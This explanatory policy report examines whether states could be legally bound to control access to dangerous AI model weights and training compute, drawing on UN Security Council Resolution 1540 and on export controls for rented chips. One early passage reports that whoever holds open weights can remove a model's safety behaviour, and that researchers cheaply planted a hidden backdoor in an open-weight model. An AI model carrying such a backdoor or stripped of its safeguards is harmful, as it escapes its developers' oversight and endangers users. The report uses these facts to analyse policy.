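# International legal mandates for controlling access to dangerous AI model weights and training compute

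## Model weights, training compute and binding mandates

An international mandate on AI would legally require states to control who can obtain certain AI models or the computing power that produces them. As far as public records show in early December 2026, no such requirement exists for either. The idea comes from arms control. Since 2004 the UN Security Council has required every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the materials for making them, away from terrorists, smugglers and other "non-State actors". Extending that duty to AI means applying it to two very different things: a model's weights, which are a computer file, and training compute, which consists of data centers full of chips.

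### From data and chips to a file

A large AI model consists of a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, plus a very long list of numbers used in them, called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on openly released models, describes the weights as capturing what the model has learned. They start out as random values. During training, a program feeds the model a passage of text, has it predict the next fragment (a "token"), and measures the error. The program then calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. When training stops, the program saves the weights to a file, and running the model no longer requires the training data or most of the chips.

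Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers). That is just short of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at its rated peak and would need nearly 300 years to train the model. Ten thousand of them, running at a realistic 40 per cent of peak, would need a little under four weeks.

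The chips exchange results at every step, so they need very fast links and usually sit at one site or a few connected ones. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required cloud companies to report clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second (roughly 100,000 H100s) with links faster than 100 gigabits a second. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual three reasons why regulators turn to compute first: a training run draws enough power to be detectable, sellers can refuse chips to a buyer, and officials can count operations. The paper also cites a doubling of frontier training compute about every six months, so the most capable models now use far more compute than the example above. Methods for training across scattered sites could weaken the case for compute controls, and the paper lists them among the threats.

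At two bytes each, the resulting 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket drive. Anyone with the file and a server with a few suitable chips can run the model without contacting the developer. The developer's filters, account checks and monitoring run on its own machines and are not part of the weights. Training can also teach the model to refuse certain requests, but further training can undo that. Microsoft and Nvidia say in a joint paper, summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, that whoever holds the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour. Researchers at the security firm ProjectDiscovery cheaply planted a hidden backdoor in an open-weight model from Alibaba (one whose weights the company had published for download), using a public dataset and a rented chip.

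According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), once a model's weights are available for download, nobody can roll back every copy, and the developer cannot make users install a fix. Stolen weights would pose the same problems, and the developer may also not know who has them.

### Four kinds of access

Debates about "access to AI" often conflate holding a model's weights, using the model through a service, owning chips, and renting time on somebody else's chips. A rule that works for one of these can fail to cover any of the others.

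Holding a model's weights is the fullest kind of access to it, and the hardest to revoke. A customer of a hosted service only sends requests to the developer's servers and receives answers, so the developer can end access at any moment. In June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known American use of export control powers against a particular frontier model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, for 18 days according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity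 and accountability?* If Anthropic had already published the weights, an order to the company would not have stopped the downloaded copies from running.

Chips are physical goods that customs officers can stop at the border, and the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China since October 2022. Renting them is harder to classify. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains "remote access" as using chips in another company's data centre without receiving any hardware, software or technology. On that reasoning, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was not an export. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips therefore appeared free to rent them in Malaysia or Singapore, according to the National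 Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

In November 2026 the Bureau moved to close that rental route. Its new rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre abroad that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Russia, Iran and other listed countries. The National Law Review calculates that the threshold is equivalent to 758 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak, that many chips would take a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. The threshold is therefore well below the size of a frontier cluster, but the rule does not cover smaller amounts. The Bureau also now maintains that a rule from 2023 already covered some of this renting, because it applied to chips exported "for an entity" in those countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes this as an expansive "clarification".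 Whether or not that reading is correct, a government with a large staff of specialists still left the status of renting unsettled for three years. An international text that covered only the ownership of chips would have the same gap from the start.

The four kinds can also be combined. Anyone with published weights can run a model on one rented server. A renter with thousands of chips, data and skilled staff can train a new model, and would then hold weights that no foreign developer ever controlled.

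### One laboratory, three countries

Suppose a laboratory has its headquarters in country A and trains its model there, rents chips in country B to run the model, and sells the service to customers in country C. Each government can regulate a different part of the business.

| | Country A: laboratory and training | Country B: rented chips | Country C: customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Can set security rules for the file and require a licence before it goes abroad | Can regulate the data centre that stores a copy | Has no copy to control, unless the weights leak or the laboratory publishes them |
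| Service | Can order the laboratory to cut off users anywhere | Can order the data centre to stop hosting the model | Can ban the service or set conditions for its sale |
| Chips owned | Can license and inspect the laboratory's own cluster | Can license chip imports and inspect data centres | Can control only chips on its own soil |
| Computing time rented | Can restrict what its companies rent abroad | Can make data centres identify customers and keep records | Can restrict what its own companies rent |

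A government could take these powers by passing a law, but few have taken all of them. The United States is the obvious real example of country A. *United States*, Tam's overview of American rules, describes a largely voluntary federal approach with firmer state laws under it. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. None of those duties is a licensing requirement for holding or sending weights. The federal government did adopt an export control on model weights in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, but never enforced it. Holland & Knight note that the November 2026 rule on renting removed it.

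Country B is easy to overlook but may matter most. To run the model on rented chips, the laboratory has to load the weights onto machines there, so a country with no AI industry can end up hosting a copy of a frontier model. Its government could build on the records of chip-hours, hardware types and power draw that cloud companies already keep for billing. Ansari rates monitoring through such records as deployable today, though each company's records cover only its own operations. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres will have to disclose chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), a weak source for the claim.

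Country C has little leverage except access to its market. In November 2026 Emmanuel Macron, the French president, proposed using such leverage, arguing that companies should have to accept a set of AI security principles, the Paris Call, before they can enter markets. The United States can also have some control, even though it is not one of the countries in the example. Under the new American rule, chips already in country B can need fresh US authorisation if the data centre starts serving a restricted customer, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This power depends on the chips' reliance on American technology, and it would shrink if other countries made comparable chips.

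The argument for a duty on every state is fairly strong for weights. A copy that leaves one country's data centre can run in any country with a few suitable chips, so one careless country can undo the precautions of all the others. The argument is weaker for training compute, because large clusters are in few places and an agreement among their host countries could cover most of them without binding other governments. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports a warning by António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon lies with two countries and a limited number of companies. But clusters can move to wherever the rules are loosest, as the trade in rented chips did, and this is the main reason to want wide coverage for compute as well.

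### What makes a mandate

A mandate is a legally binding duty on states to control something within their territory. Most of the instruments that made news in 2026 are not mandates, because they either are not legally binding or bind parties other than states.

In September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, which means it is not legally binding. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to have an outside auditor by the end of the month and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, 2026). These deadlines make the commitments easier to check but do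 not make them law. A day later, the Ditchley Foundation published principles for responsible AI at a gathering of the major companies in Britain, and these are also guidelines (Associated Press, *King Charles III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles*, 2026). Governments have made voluntary commitments too, including the Paris Call, which 18 heads of state and government had signed by late November.

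UN General Assembly resolutions on matters of this kind are only recommendations, however many states support them. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution that only called for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, and in mid-November a conference of 128 countries in Geneva was still deciding whether to open them, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. A Russian-sponsored draft on AI governance passed in committee that month by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, while CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports 42. The full Assembly will consider the draft in December. Adoption would not oblige any state to guard model weights or compute, and the draft favors wider access. Its sponsors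 want developing countries to have more access to AI and oppose a monopoly by a few companies and states. Anyone proposing a duty to restrict access will need an answer for the governments that voted for the draft.

A national export control carries penalties, but it binds only exporters and their customers, and the government that wrote it can withdraw it. In November, a single US document created the control on rented computing power and deleted the control on weights. Such a rule places no legal duty on other governments, though it can put pressure on them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which contains the text of the rule, threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the US export control system. The EU's AI Act reaches further than most national laws, but its duties on general-purpose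 models apply to the companies that supply them in the EU, and it cannot bind states outside the EU.

Binding mandates can come from treaties, which bind the states that join them, or from Security Council decisions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which can bind every UN member. The closest existing model for an AI mandate is a Council decision, Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in April 2004. It requires all states to pass laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to non-State actors and to control related materials at home. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* traces the resolution to fears of terrorism after 2001 and to the growing role of private manufacturers, shippers and brokers in the weapons trade. Two months before the vote, the Pakistani physicist A. Q. Khan had confessed on television to running a network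 that sold to states' nuclear programmes. Resolution 1540 covered all states at once, whereas the weapons treaties of the time had different memberships and left gaps, and a 2003 American scheme for intercepting suspect shipments was voluntary and by invitation only. However, the resolution came without sanctions, and the experts who serve its monitoring committee may not approach a government unprompted.

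Nothing comparable covers weights or compute. In April 2026 Ansari found international proposals for controlling compute still at the conceptual or early negotiating stage, and the events of late November suggest that little has changed. On 23 November Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk within a year, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that the next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and on ways to verify risks. His requests imply that none of these exist yet. The framework he wants is "principles-based", which need not mean binding, and the General Assembly's next meeting on AI, on 15 December, is informal.

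The question is whether states could be legally bound to control access to some model weights and training compute, and whether such a duty would work. A duty that covered every model would include software that students run on laptops, so drafters have to specify which files and computing clusters count. Someone also has to be able to tell when a state has failed to control them, which is hard with weights because a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place.

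## The Security Council's power to bind every state

The Security Council can bind every UN member because each state agrees when it joins to carry out the Council's decisions. Since 2001, lawyers and governments have disputed whether that agreement also covers general rules that are written for all countries and have no end date. Resolution 1540 was the second set of such rules.

### From a finding to a duty

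The power rests on a few articles of the Charter, the UN's founding treaty. Under Article 24, members give the Council primary responsibility for peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. Before the Council can use its strongest powers, which are in Chapter VII, it must find, under Article 39, a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It did so in the first paragraph of Resolution 1540, where it called the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to international peace and security.

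After such a finding, the Council can take measures short of armed force under Article 41, which lists cutting off trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations as examples. Ahlström notes in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, a legal analysis for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, that this list is not exhaustive. An order to pass a law can therefore count as a measure too. Article 42 allows force where the milder measures would not be enough.

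Article 25 of the UN Charter commits members to "accept and carry out" the Council's decisions. Under Article 103, duties under the Charter override conflicting duties under any other treaty. *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a briefing for the London institute Chatham House (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, 2004), applies this priority to Chapter VII decisions as well. If the Council ordered states to stop exporting some item, a government could not use a trade agreement as an excuse. The Council can also decline to use this priority, as it did in Resolution 1540, which specified that none of the new duties should conflict with the three main weapons treaties.

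Article 2(7) of the Charter protects national law-making by barring the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII. A trade embargo easily fits that exception, but a general order to pass criminal laws, like the one in Resolution 1540, fits less well, particularly as the resolution's sponsors kept insisting that it was not about enforcement. The better defense of such an order is probably that smuggling weapons across borders was never an essentially domestic matter.

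### Votes and verbs

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit on the Council permanently, and the General Assembly elects ten other members for two years each. A decision on anything except procedure needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. By long practice, an abstention by a permanent member does not count as a veto. The five permanent members need four more votes to pass a resolution, so seven elected members can also block one by withholding their votes.

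A member that is party to a dispute must abstain from votes on it under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement. Chapter VII has no such rule, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself.

Article 25 of the UN Charter makes only the Security Council's decisions binding, so the WTO's *United Nations Security Council resolutions and export controls* is too broad in describing all Council resolutions as binding. A single resolution can contain both orders and requests, which lawyers distinguish by the verb that opens each numbered paragraph. "Decides" marks a binding duty, while "calls upon" usually marks a request. In Resolution 1540, the Council decided that all states must outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-State actors, but only called upon them to promote the treaties on those weapons. Pakistan had asked the drafters to group the "decides"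 paragraphs together as numbers 1 to 5. Its ambassador, Munir Akram, told the Council that legally binding obligations arose only from those five, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004).

The verb does not always show whether a provision is binding, because Article 41 itself allows the Council to "call upon" members to apply measures it has decided on. The context therefore matters too. Brazil and Algeria argued in 2004 that Article 25 made every decision binding anyway, so the Council had no need to invoke Chapter VII. Spain wanted the reference to Chapter VII because it would put the binding force beyond doubt and send a political message. The sponsors kept it. A drafter who wants to avoid later arguments would likewise make the finding, invoke Chapter VII and write "decides".

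### From one crisis to a general rule

Before 2001 the Council used Chapter VII mainly on particular conflicts. It imposed disarmament on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War and set up criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda. Some of its earlier statements on the spread of weapons also responded to events, such as its declaration in June 1998, after India and Pakistan had tested nuclear devices, that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was a threat to peace.

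Ahlström uses Council "legislation" to mean general obligations that are not limited to a specific situation. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst draw a similar distinction between the newer resolutions, which deal with a form of behaviour, and the older ones, which dealt with particular instances of it. Sanctions on one country end when the Council lifts them, and most governments only have to stop dealing with the target. Under a general rule, a government has to write and enforce laws even if no terrorist or smuggler has ever operated in its territory.

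The Council took this step with Resolution 1373, on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. It found that the attacks, "like any act of international terrorism", were a threat to peace. Because this finding covered all international terrorism, the Council could go beyond responding to those attacks. It required every state to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets, among many other measures, and it created a Counter-Terrorism Committee to receive governments' reports.

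Within three years, governments were citing Resolution 1373 as a precedent. At the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), Angola's ambassador called it an unprecedented step that had brought legislation into force for all states, and he welcomed the weapons draft as consistent with it. Spain's ambassador argued that the draft continued the work of 2001 and that leaving out Chapter VII this time would be hard to understand. But India's ambassador, V. K. Nambiar, complained that the counter-terrorism resolutions had produced repetitive reports and burdensome bureaucracy without matching results.

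### Seven months of negotiation

President George W. Bush proposed what became Resolution 1540 in a speech to the General Assembly on 23 September 2003, asking the Council to call on all UN members to criminalise the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, adopt strict export controls and secure sensitive materials within their borders. American and British diplomats discussed the early versions, then brought in the other three permanent members, including Russia, which had its own informal draft. According to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, an American draft circulated among the five in December. The elected members received an agreed text only about a month before the vote.

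The sponsors then held meetings with other governments, including one on 6 April with the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland asked for an open debate, an unusual procedure for a draft resolution, and it took place on 22 April. More than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak, so the president of the Council limited each speech to four minutes. "Those who are bound should be heard," the Philippine ambassador said. According to Ahlström, most speakers agreed that the substance was important, and most also had reservations about the Council legislating for everyone else.

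In the consultations, China had the sponsors delete a reference to interdiction, meaning the interception of suspect shipments. The sponsors also added a mention of disarmament, extended the life of the monitoring committee from six months to two years, and made clear that no state would have to join a treaty against its will. Pakistan welcomed their insertion of the word "henceforth" because it meant that the duties did not apply to past events, which suited its government so soon after A. Q. Khan's confession.

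On 28 April all fifteen members voted in favour. Every permanent member except China sponsored the text, along with the Philippines, Romania and Spain. Spain's ambassador said the Council was legislating for the entire international community, but Akram said it "cannot legislate for the world" and that the text left specific legislation to each state.

### The case against Council legislation

The legal objection is that the Council has only the powers the Charter gives it, and that these do not include general law-making. Nambiar (2004), in *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India*, called such law-making "a function not envisaged in the Charter". Iran, Indonesia and Egypt argued similarly. Even Algeria, which voted for the resolution, said that the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate and that the Council was acting exceptionally. Akram added that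 the danger of non-State actors obtaining such weapons might be real but was not imminent, and so was not a threat to the peace under Article 39.

Ahlström notes that the Charter lets the General Assembly and the Council only make recommendations on the general level of armaments. Some lawyers conclude that the Council can lawfully impose binding rules on armaments only for specific situations, such as Iraq's.

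Making law through the Council also bypasses the consent that treaties require. Governments negotiate and sign a treaty, and a parliament can refuse to ratify it. When the Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, 176 of the UN's 191 members had no vote. Akram told the Council that a body of 15 states was not representative. Nambiar wrote that India would not accept norms prescribed from outside on matters for its own parliament if they were contrary to its constitution or interests. A defender can reply that all members agreed, under Article 24, that the Council acts on their behalf. Critics can reasonably answer that governments agreed only to let the Council manage crises, which is different from letting it write permanent laws.

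The veto also gives the permanent members a privileged position. Akram argued that the Council could not enforce the disarmament obligations of the five members that hold both nuclear weapons and the veto. The British ambassador, Emyr Jones Parry, replied that the new duties applied "without favour" to permanent members as well. Both were correct, since the five have the same legal duties as other states, but any of them that ignored the resolution could veto the Council's response.

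A country that considers a resolution unlawful has almost nowhere to challenge it. "But who will monitor the monitors?" Nambiar asked in the open debate. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst report a dispute over whether any court may review the Council's decisions, and they conclude that states must treat a resolution as valid unless the International Court of Justice takes up the matter. Article 25 refers to decisions "in accordance with the present Charter", which could be read as giving governments more leeway. Some lawyers reject that reading because it would let each state judge for itself which decisions bind it. One court, the Yugoslavia tribunal, examined the Council's powers in the 1995 *Tadić* case and upheld them, but it was ruling on its own creation, and the Council had set it up for a single conflict.

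### How well the replies hold up

The Charter's wording gives little support to the claim that it rules out general obligations. Article 39 refers to "any threat to the peace" and does not require the threat to be imminent or to come from a particular place. Ahlström concludes that the supposed limit to specific situations comes from the Council's past practice, not from the article's wording. He cautiously finds nothing in the Charter that makes Resolution 1540 "manifestly" unlawful, and he leaves open whether such resolutions are effective or legitimate.

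Supporters relied heavily on urgency. The British delegation pointed out that al-Qaeda had experimented with chemicals and toxins, and that the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo metro had shown what a small group could do. Singapore's ambassador agreed that a treaty would be ideal but said it could take years. Even India acknowledged the time pressure. But urgency justifies only a temporary measure, and several governments supported the resolution on that basis. Switzerland wanted a provisional regime with a later review, New Zealand described the draft as a stopgap, and Pakistan hoped treaties would relieve the Council of its exceptional role. Instead, the Council extended the committee's two-year mandate in 2006, and the committee was on its twentieth programme of work in 2023, according to the WTO.

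The treaties had gaps, some larger than others. Governments had written them mainly to stop states from arming other states. Pakistan objected that they already covered most of the problem. Its objection had some merit for chemical weapons, because that convention requires its members to pass criminal laws against private acquisition. The biological weapons treaty has a similar but less detailed provision. The nuclear treaty was a bigger problem, since India and Pakistan were among the states outside it, and amending it would probably have taken years of difficult bargaining. New Zealand's ambassador welcomed the prospect of restraining states that had chosen to stay outside the treaties. This prospect worried India, and Nambiar insisted that his country would accept no obligation from a treaty it had not signed or ratified.

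A defect in the Council's authority might also matter less if states later accept the result. Ahlström treats the level of implementation as the main sign of acceptance, and he cites an argument that consistent practice by members can validate a resolution that exceeded the Council's powers. Pakistan's conduct gives this some support. It attacked an earlier version of the text, then voted for the final one six days later and said that it had already fulfilled most of the requirements. But a state can comply without accepting the Council's authority. India said that it ran strict export controls as a matter of national policy, while rejecting the Council's right to prescribe them. The dispute also continued after the vote. Reaching Critical Will reports that in a Council debate in February 2007, Indonesia was still uneasy about the legislative role and Cuba about "deliberately ambiguous provisions".

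### A precedent for new subjects

In the open debate, Mexico's ambassador worried that the resolution would set a precedent for "other new issues on the world agenda", according to the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting (Resumption 1)* (2004). To a considerable extent, it did. The Council has shown that it can treat a type of conduct as a threat to the peace without waiting for an attack, and that it can order every state to regulate private persons and companies. Article 39 does not limit this power to weapons or terrorism. A government that opposed a similar resolution on AI would be unlikely to persuade a court to annul it.

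But the precedent is narrower than the legal power. Resolutions 1373 and 1540 both dealt with terrorism, on which governments already broadly agreed. When the Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, it had been describing the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a threat to peace for twelve years, and three treaties already banned or restricted them. The Council was largely asking states to enforce, against private persons, prohibitions that most of them had accepted for themselves. No such treaty covers model weights or training compute, so a resolution would have to create the basic rule as well as the duty to enforce it. The Council would also have to make a political judgement about whether AI counts as a threat to the peace.

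The sponsors of Resolution 1540 secured a unanimous vote in 2004 by promising that the text did not authorise force, that each government would choose its own laws, and that any enforcement would need a new decision. Several governments also accepted the resolution because they saw it as an exception. The vote therefore does not show that states will accept whatever the Council decides. Each time the Council legislates, it becomes harder to present a new resolution as an exception, and the sponsors of one on AI would have to explain why governments could not negotiate a treaty instead.

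## What Resolution 1540 requires states to do

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* requires every state to give no support to non-State actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to prohibit those actors' activities by law, and to control the weapons and related materials at home. These binding duties are in the first three of the resolution's twelve numbered paragraphs, and a footnote defines the main terms. How much a government must do depends on what counts as "related materials" and on who judges whether its measures are "appropriate" and "effective".

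### Support, prohibition and control

Paragraph 1 bars states from giving "any form of support" to non-State actors that try to develop, acquire, manufacture, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. Ahlström takes this to include supplying the weapons themselves, money for a weapons programme, and goods and technology that could help to make a weapon. A government that has never supported such a group can comply without taking any action.

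Paragraph 2 requires each state to "adopt and enforce" laws that prohibit any non-State actor from doing those seven things, attempting them, taking part as an accomplice, or assisting or financing them. The phrase "in particular for terrorist purposes" sets a priority but does not narrow the ban, which must also cover a smuggler who only wants money. Datan (2005) notes in *Security Council Resolution 1540* that the resolution does not rely on any definition of "terrorist".

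By April 2006, several governments had told the 1540 Committee, which monitors the resolution, that their export controls or steps taken under the weapons treaties satisfied paragraph 2. According to Ahlström, the Committee disagreed. An export law alone does not stop anyone from building a weapon inside the country, and the treaties deal mainly with what states do to each other. The Committee also warned that laws against terrorist groups acquiring such weapons were too narrow, because the resolution covers every non-State actor.

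Paragraph 2 does not mention related materials. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst point out that this term matters only for paragraph 3. A state therefore has to outlaw private possession of a biological weapon, but it does not have to outlaw private possession of microbes or equipment with peaceful uses. It has to control them, and paragraph 3 lists the controls:

- (a) measures to account for the items and secure them in production, use, storage and transport;
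- (b) physical protection;
- (c) border controls and policing against smuggling and illicit brokering, which means arranging deals between other parties;
- (d) controls on exports, transit, trans-shipment (moving cargo from one carrier to another on the way) and re-export, on the financing and transport behind that trade, and on end users, the people who finally receive the goods, with criminal or civil penalties for breaking export control laws.

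These controls must also apply to a state's own laboratories and arsenals, since paragraph 3 is not limited to non-State actors. This duty is by far the most expensive of the three, and Ahlström observes that many developing countries could find it totally unrealistic because they lack the resources. The Council recognised the difficulty in paragraph 7, but only invited other states to offer help.

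### Three definitions in a footnote

Council decisions rarely define their terms, and Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst report that the definitions in Resolution 1540 caused difficulty in the negotiations.

A non-State actor is a person or organisation "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in activities that the resolution covers. The definition depends on authorisation, regardless of motive or ownership. An ordinary company that ships chemical weapons without government authorisation is a non-State actor, and so is a scientist at a state laboratory who secretly sells material, at least for that sale. A government can take a person or company out of the category by authorising the activity. Paragraph 2 therefore does little about a state that runs a weapons programme through its own contractors, which is a matter for the treaties.

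"Means of delivery" covers missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems that can deliver the weapons and are "specially designed for such use". Earlier drafts also covered systems intended for that use. The final wording protects the ordinary trade in drones and rockets, but a terrorist who fitted a sprayer to a farm drone could argue that it was not specially designed to deliver weapons. Pakistan asked who would judge a system's design, which the resolution does not specify. Ahlström concludes that few existing systems other than nuclear delivery vehicles meet the definition.

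Related materials are "materials, equipment and technology covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements", together with items on national control lists. Both kinds must be usable for the weapons or their means of delivery. A control list is an official list of items that nobody may export, or sometimes hold, without permission. The "arrangements" are informal groups of supplier countries that coordinate their export controls. According to Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, in 2004 the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological items, had just over 30 members, the Missile Technology Control Regime had fewer than 40, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group had 40.

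The Australia Group, for example, lists corrosion-resistant reactor vessels, which are tanks for chemical production. In a member country, such a vessel is clearly related material. Elsewhere, whether it counts depends on what "covered" means. On a broad reading, an item is covered once any relevant arrangement lists it, so every state has to control it. Pakistan rejected this reading and told the Council that lists drawn up by "closed regimes" could not be imposed on states outside them. A government that shares Pakistan's view and has no list of its own has to control the vessel only if a treaty covers it.

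The resolution does not name the treaties or arrangements it refers to, and Ahlström adds that it does not specify whose national list counts. Of the 129 states that had reported by April 2006, 66 had chemical items on their lists and 59 had biological ones. A shipment that needs a licence in one port could therefore pass through another port unlicensed. The open wording also lets the resolution's scope grow without another Council vote whenever a government or supplier group adds an item to its list.

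### Orders and requests

The first five numbered paragraphs all open with "decides", but only three of them impose duties of control on states.

| Paragraph | Content | Verb | Effect on states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No support to non-State actors | Decides | Binding |
| 2 | Laws against their activities | Decides | Binding |
| 3 | Domestic controls | Decides | Binding |
| 4 | Committee, and a first report within six months | Decides (committee); calls upon (report) | Report only requested |
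| 5 | Existing treaties unaffected | Decides | Binding rule for reading the text, with no control duty |
| 6 | National control lists | Calls upon | Requested |
| 7 | Help for states that need it | Invites | Requested |
| 8–10 | Treaties, informing industry, dialogue, joint action against smuggling | Calls upon | Requested |
| 11–12 | Monitoring and possible further decisions | Expresses its intention; decides | None for now |

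Reporting on national controls is therefore voluntary in law, although governments are under political pressure to do it. The 1540 Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting* leave the format and contents of reports to each state. States must report violations, however, because the Council decided in Resolutions 2118 (2013) and 2298 (2016) that members "shall inform immediately the Security Council" of any violation of Resolution 1540.

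Paragraph 5 bars any reading of the resolution that conflicts with the three main weapons treaties. It also protects the roles of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies nuclear commitments, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which verifies chemical ones. A government therefore cannot use Resolution 1540 to avoid an inspection that a treaty entitles those bodies to make, or to deny another state its treaty right to peaceful technology.

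Like the treaties, the preamble affirms that non-proliferation should not hamper peaceful cooperation, but it adds that peaceful use should not be "a cover for proliferation". Ahlström regards this addition as qualifying the right to peaceful use. A preamble creates no duties, but it can influence how lawyers interpret the paragraphs that do.

Paragraph 3(d) requires states to control exports, but paragraph 6 only asks them to develop control lists. Customs officers can hardly stop unlicensed goods without knowing which goods need a licence. Some countries also have "catch-all" controls, which let officials stop unlisted goods, but these normally supplement a list. A state that ignores the request for a list will probably struggle to meet its binding duty to control exports.

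### "Appropriate effective"

Paragraphs 2 and 3 use the phrase "appropriate effective" five times, to describe the required laws, accounting measures, physical protection, border controls and export controls. The resolution sets no criteria for either word, and Ahlström concludes that each state essentially decides what they require. Governments have more discretion because they adopt laws "in accordance with their national procedures", and their border and police measures have to fit their existing legal powers.

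Some of this flexibility is sensible, because a small island state with no chemical industry does not need the licensing system of a major exporter. The United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2325 (2016), Calling for Framework to Keep Terrorists* (2016) reports that New Zealand's foreign minister, Murray McCully, told the Council that year that it was neither sensible nor realistic to place the same administrative and reporting burdens on Tuvalu or Nauru as on France. A single detailed standard would have either been too weak for countries with large weapons-related industries or put many others in breach immediately. It would also have been much harder to negotiate in seven months.

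States cannot use the word "appropriate" to avoid a duty entirely, however. Some thought they needed no rules on accounting or physical protection because they had no relevant materials on their territory. Ahlström recounts that the Committee replied in 2006 that the resolution was a "direct and binding requirement" for all states. Smugglers could move materials through states that had no rules.

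A breach of Resolution 1540 is easiest to establish when a state has passed no law at all. Once a state has some law, a critic has to show that it is inappropriate or ineffective, and there is no agreed measure of either. Results are also a poor guide, because a thief can defeat a good security system and a bad one may go untested for years. Lawyers often use the published record of a treaty's drafting to settle what vague terms mean, but the negotiators of Resolution 1540 published no such record.

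Governments also disagree about whether anyone should make such a judgement. When the Council extended the Committee's mandate in February 2022, Russia cautioned against letting the Committee become "an invigilator, controller or judge", according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022). The Council could still find a state in breach, subject to the veto.

The Stimson Center finds that sharing model laws and effective practices has led to a common understanding of "appropriate" and "effective." A government whose rules fall far short of that understanding may find them harder to defend. But model laws are only advice, and the government can reply that its circumstances are different.

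### A laboratory with a dangerous pathogen

A hypothetical public health laboratory keeps the anthrax bacterium to test samples from sick animals. The bacterium is on the country's control list, so it is indisputably related material.

The government first needs a law. The law could forbid anyone to hold the bacterium without a permit, put a ministry in charge of permits and inspections, and give police and customs officers the power to act. A separate provision would ban biological weapons outright, as paragraph 2 requires. An employee who sold a vial to a weapon-maker would count as a non-State actor, even if the government employed them, because they would be acting without the state's authority.

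Paragraph 3(a) calls for an inventory. The laboratory could record the strain in each vial, its place in the freezer, who took it out, and whether staff used it up, destroyed it or sent it elsewhere. But because bacteria multiply, an employee could take a trace from one vial, grow it at home and leave every vial in place, so a correct count does not prove that nothing was taken. Model weights pose the same problem because someone can copy them and leave the original in place.

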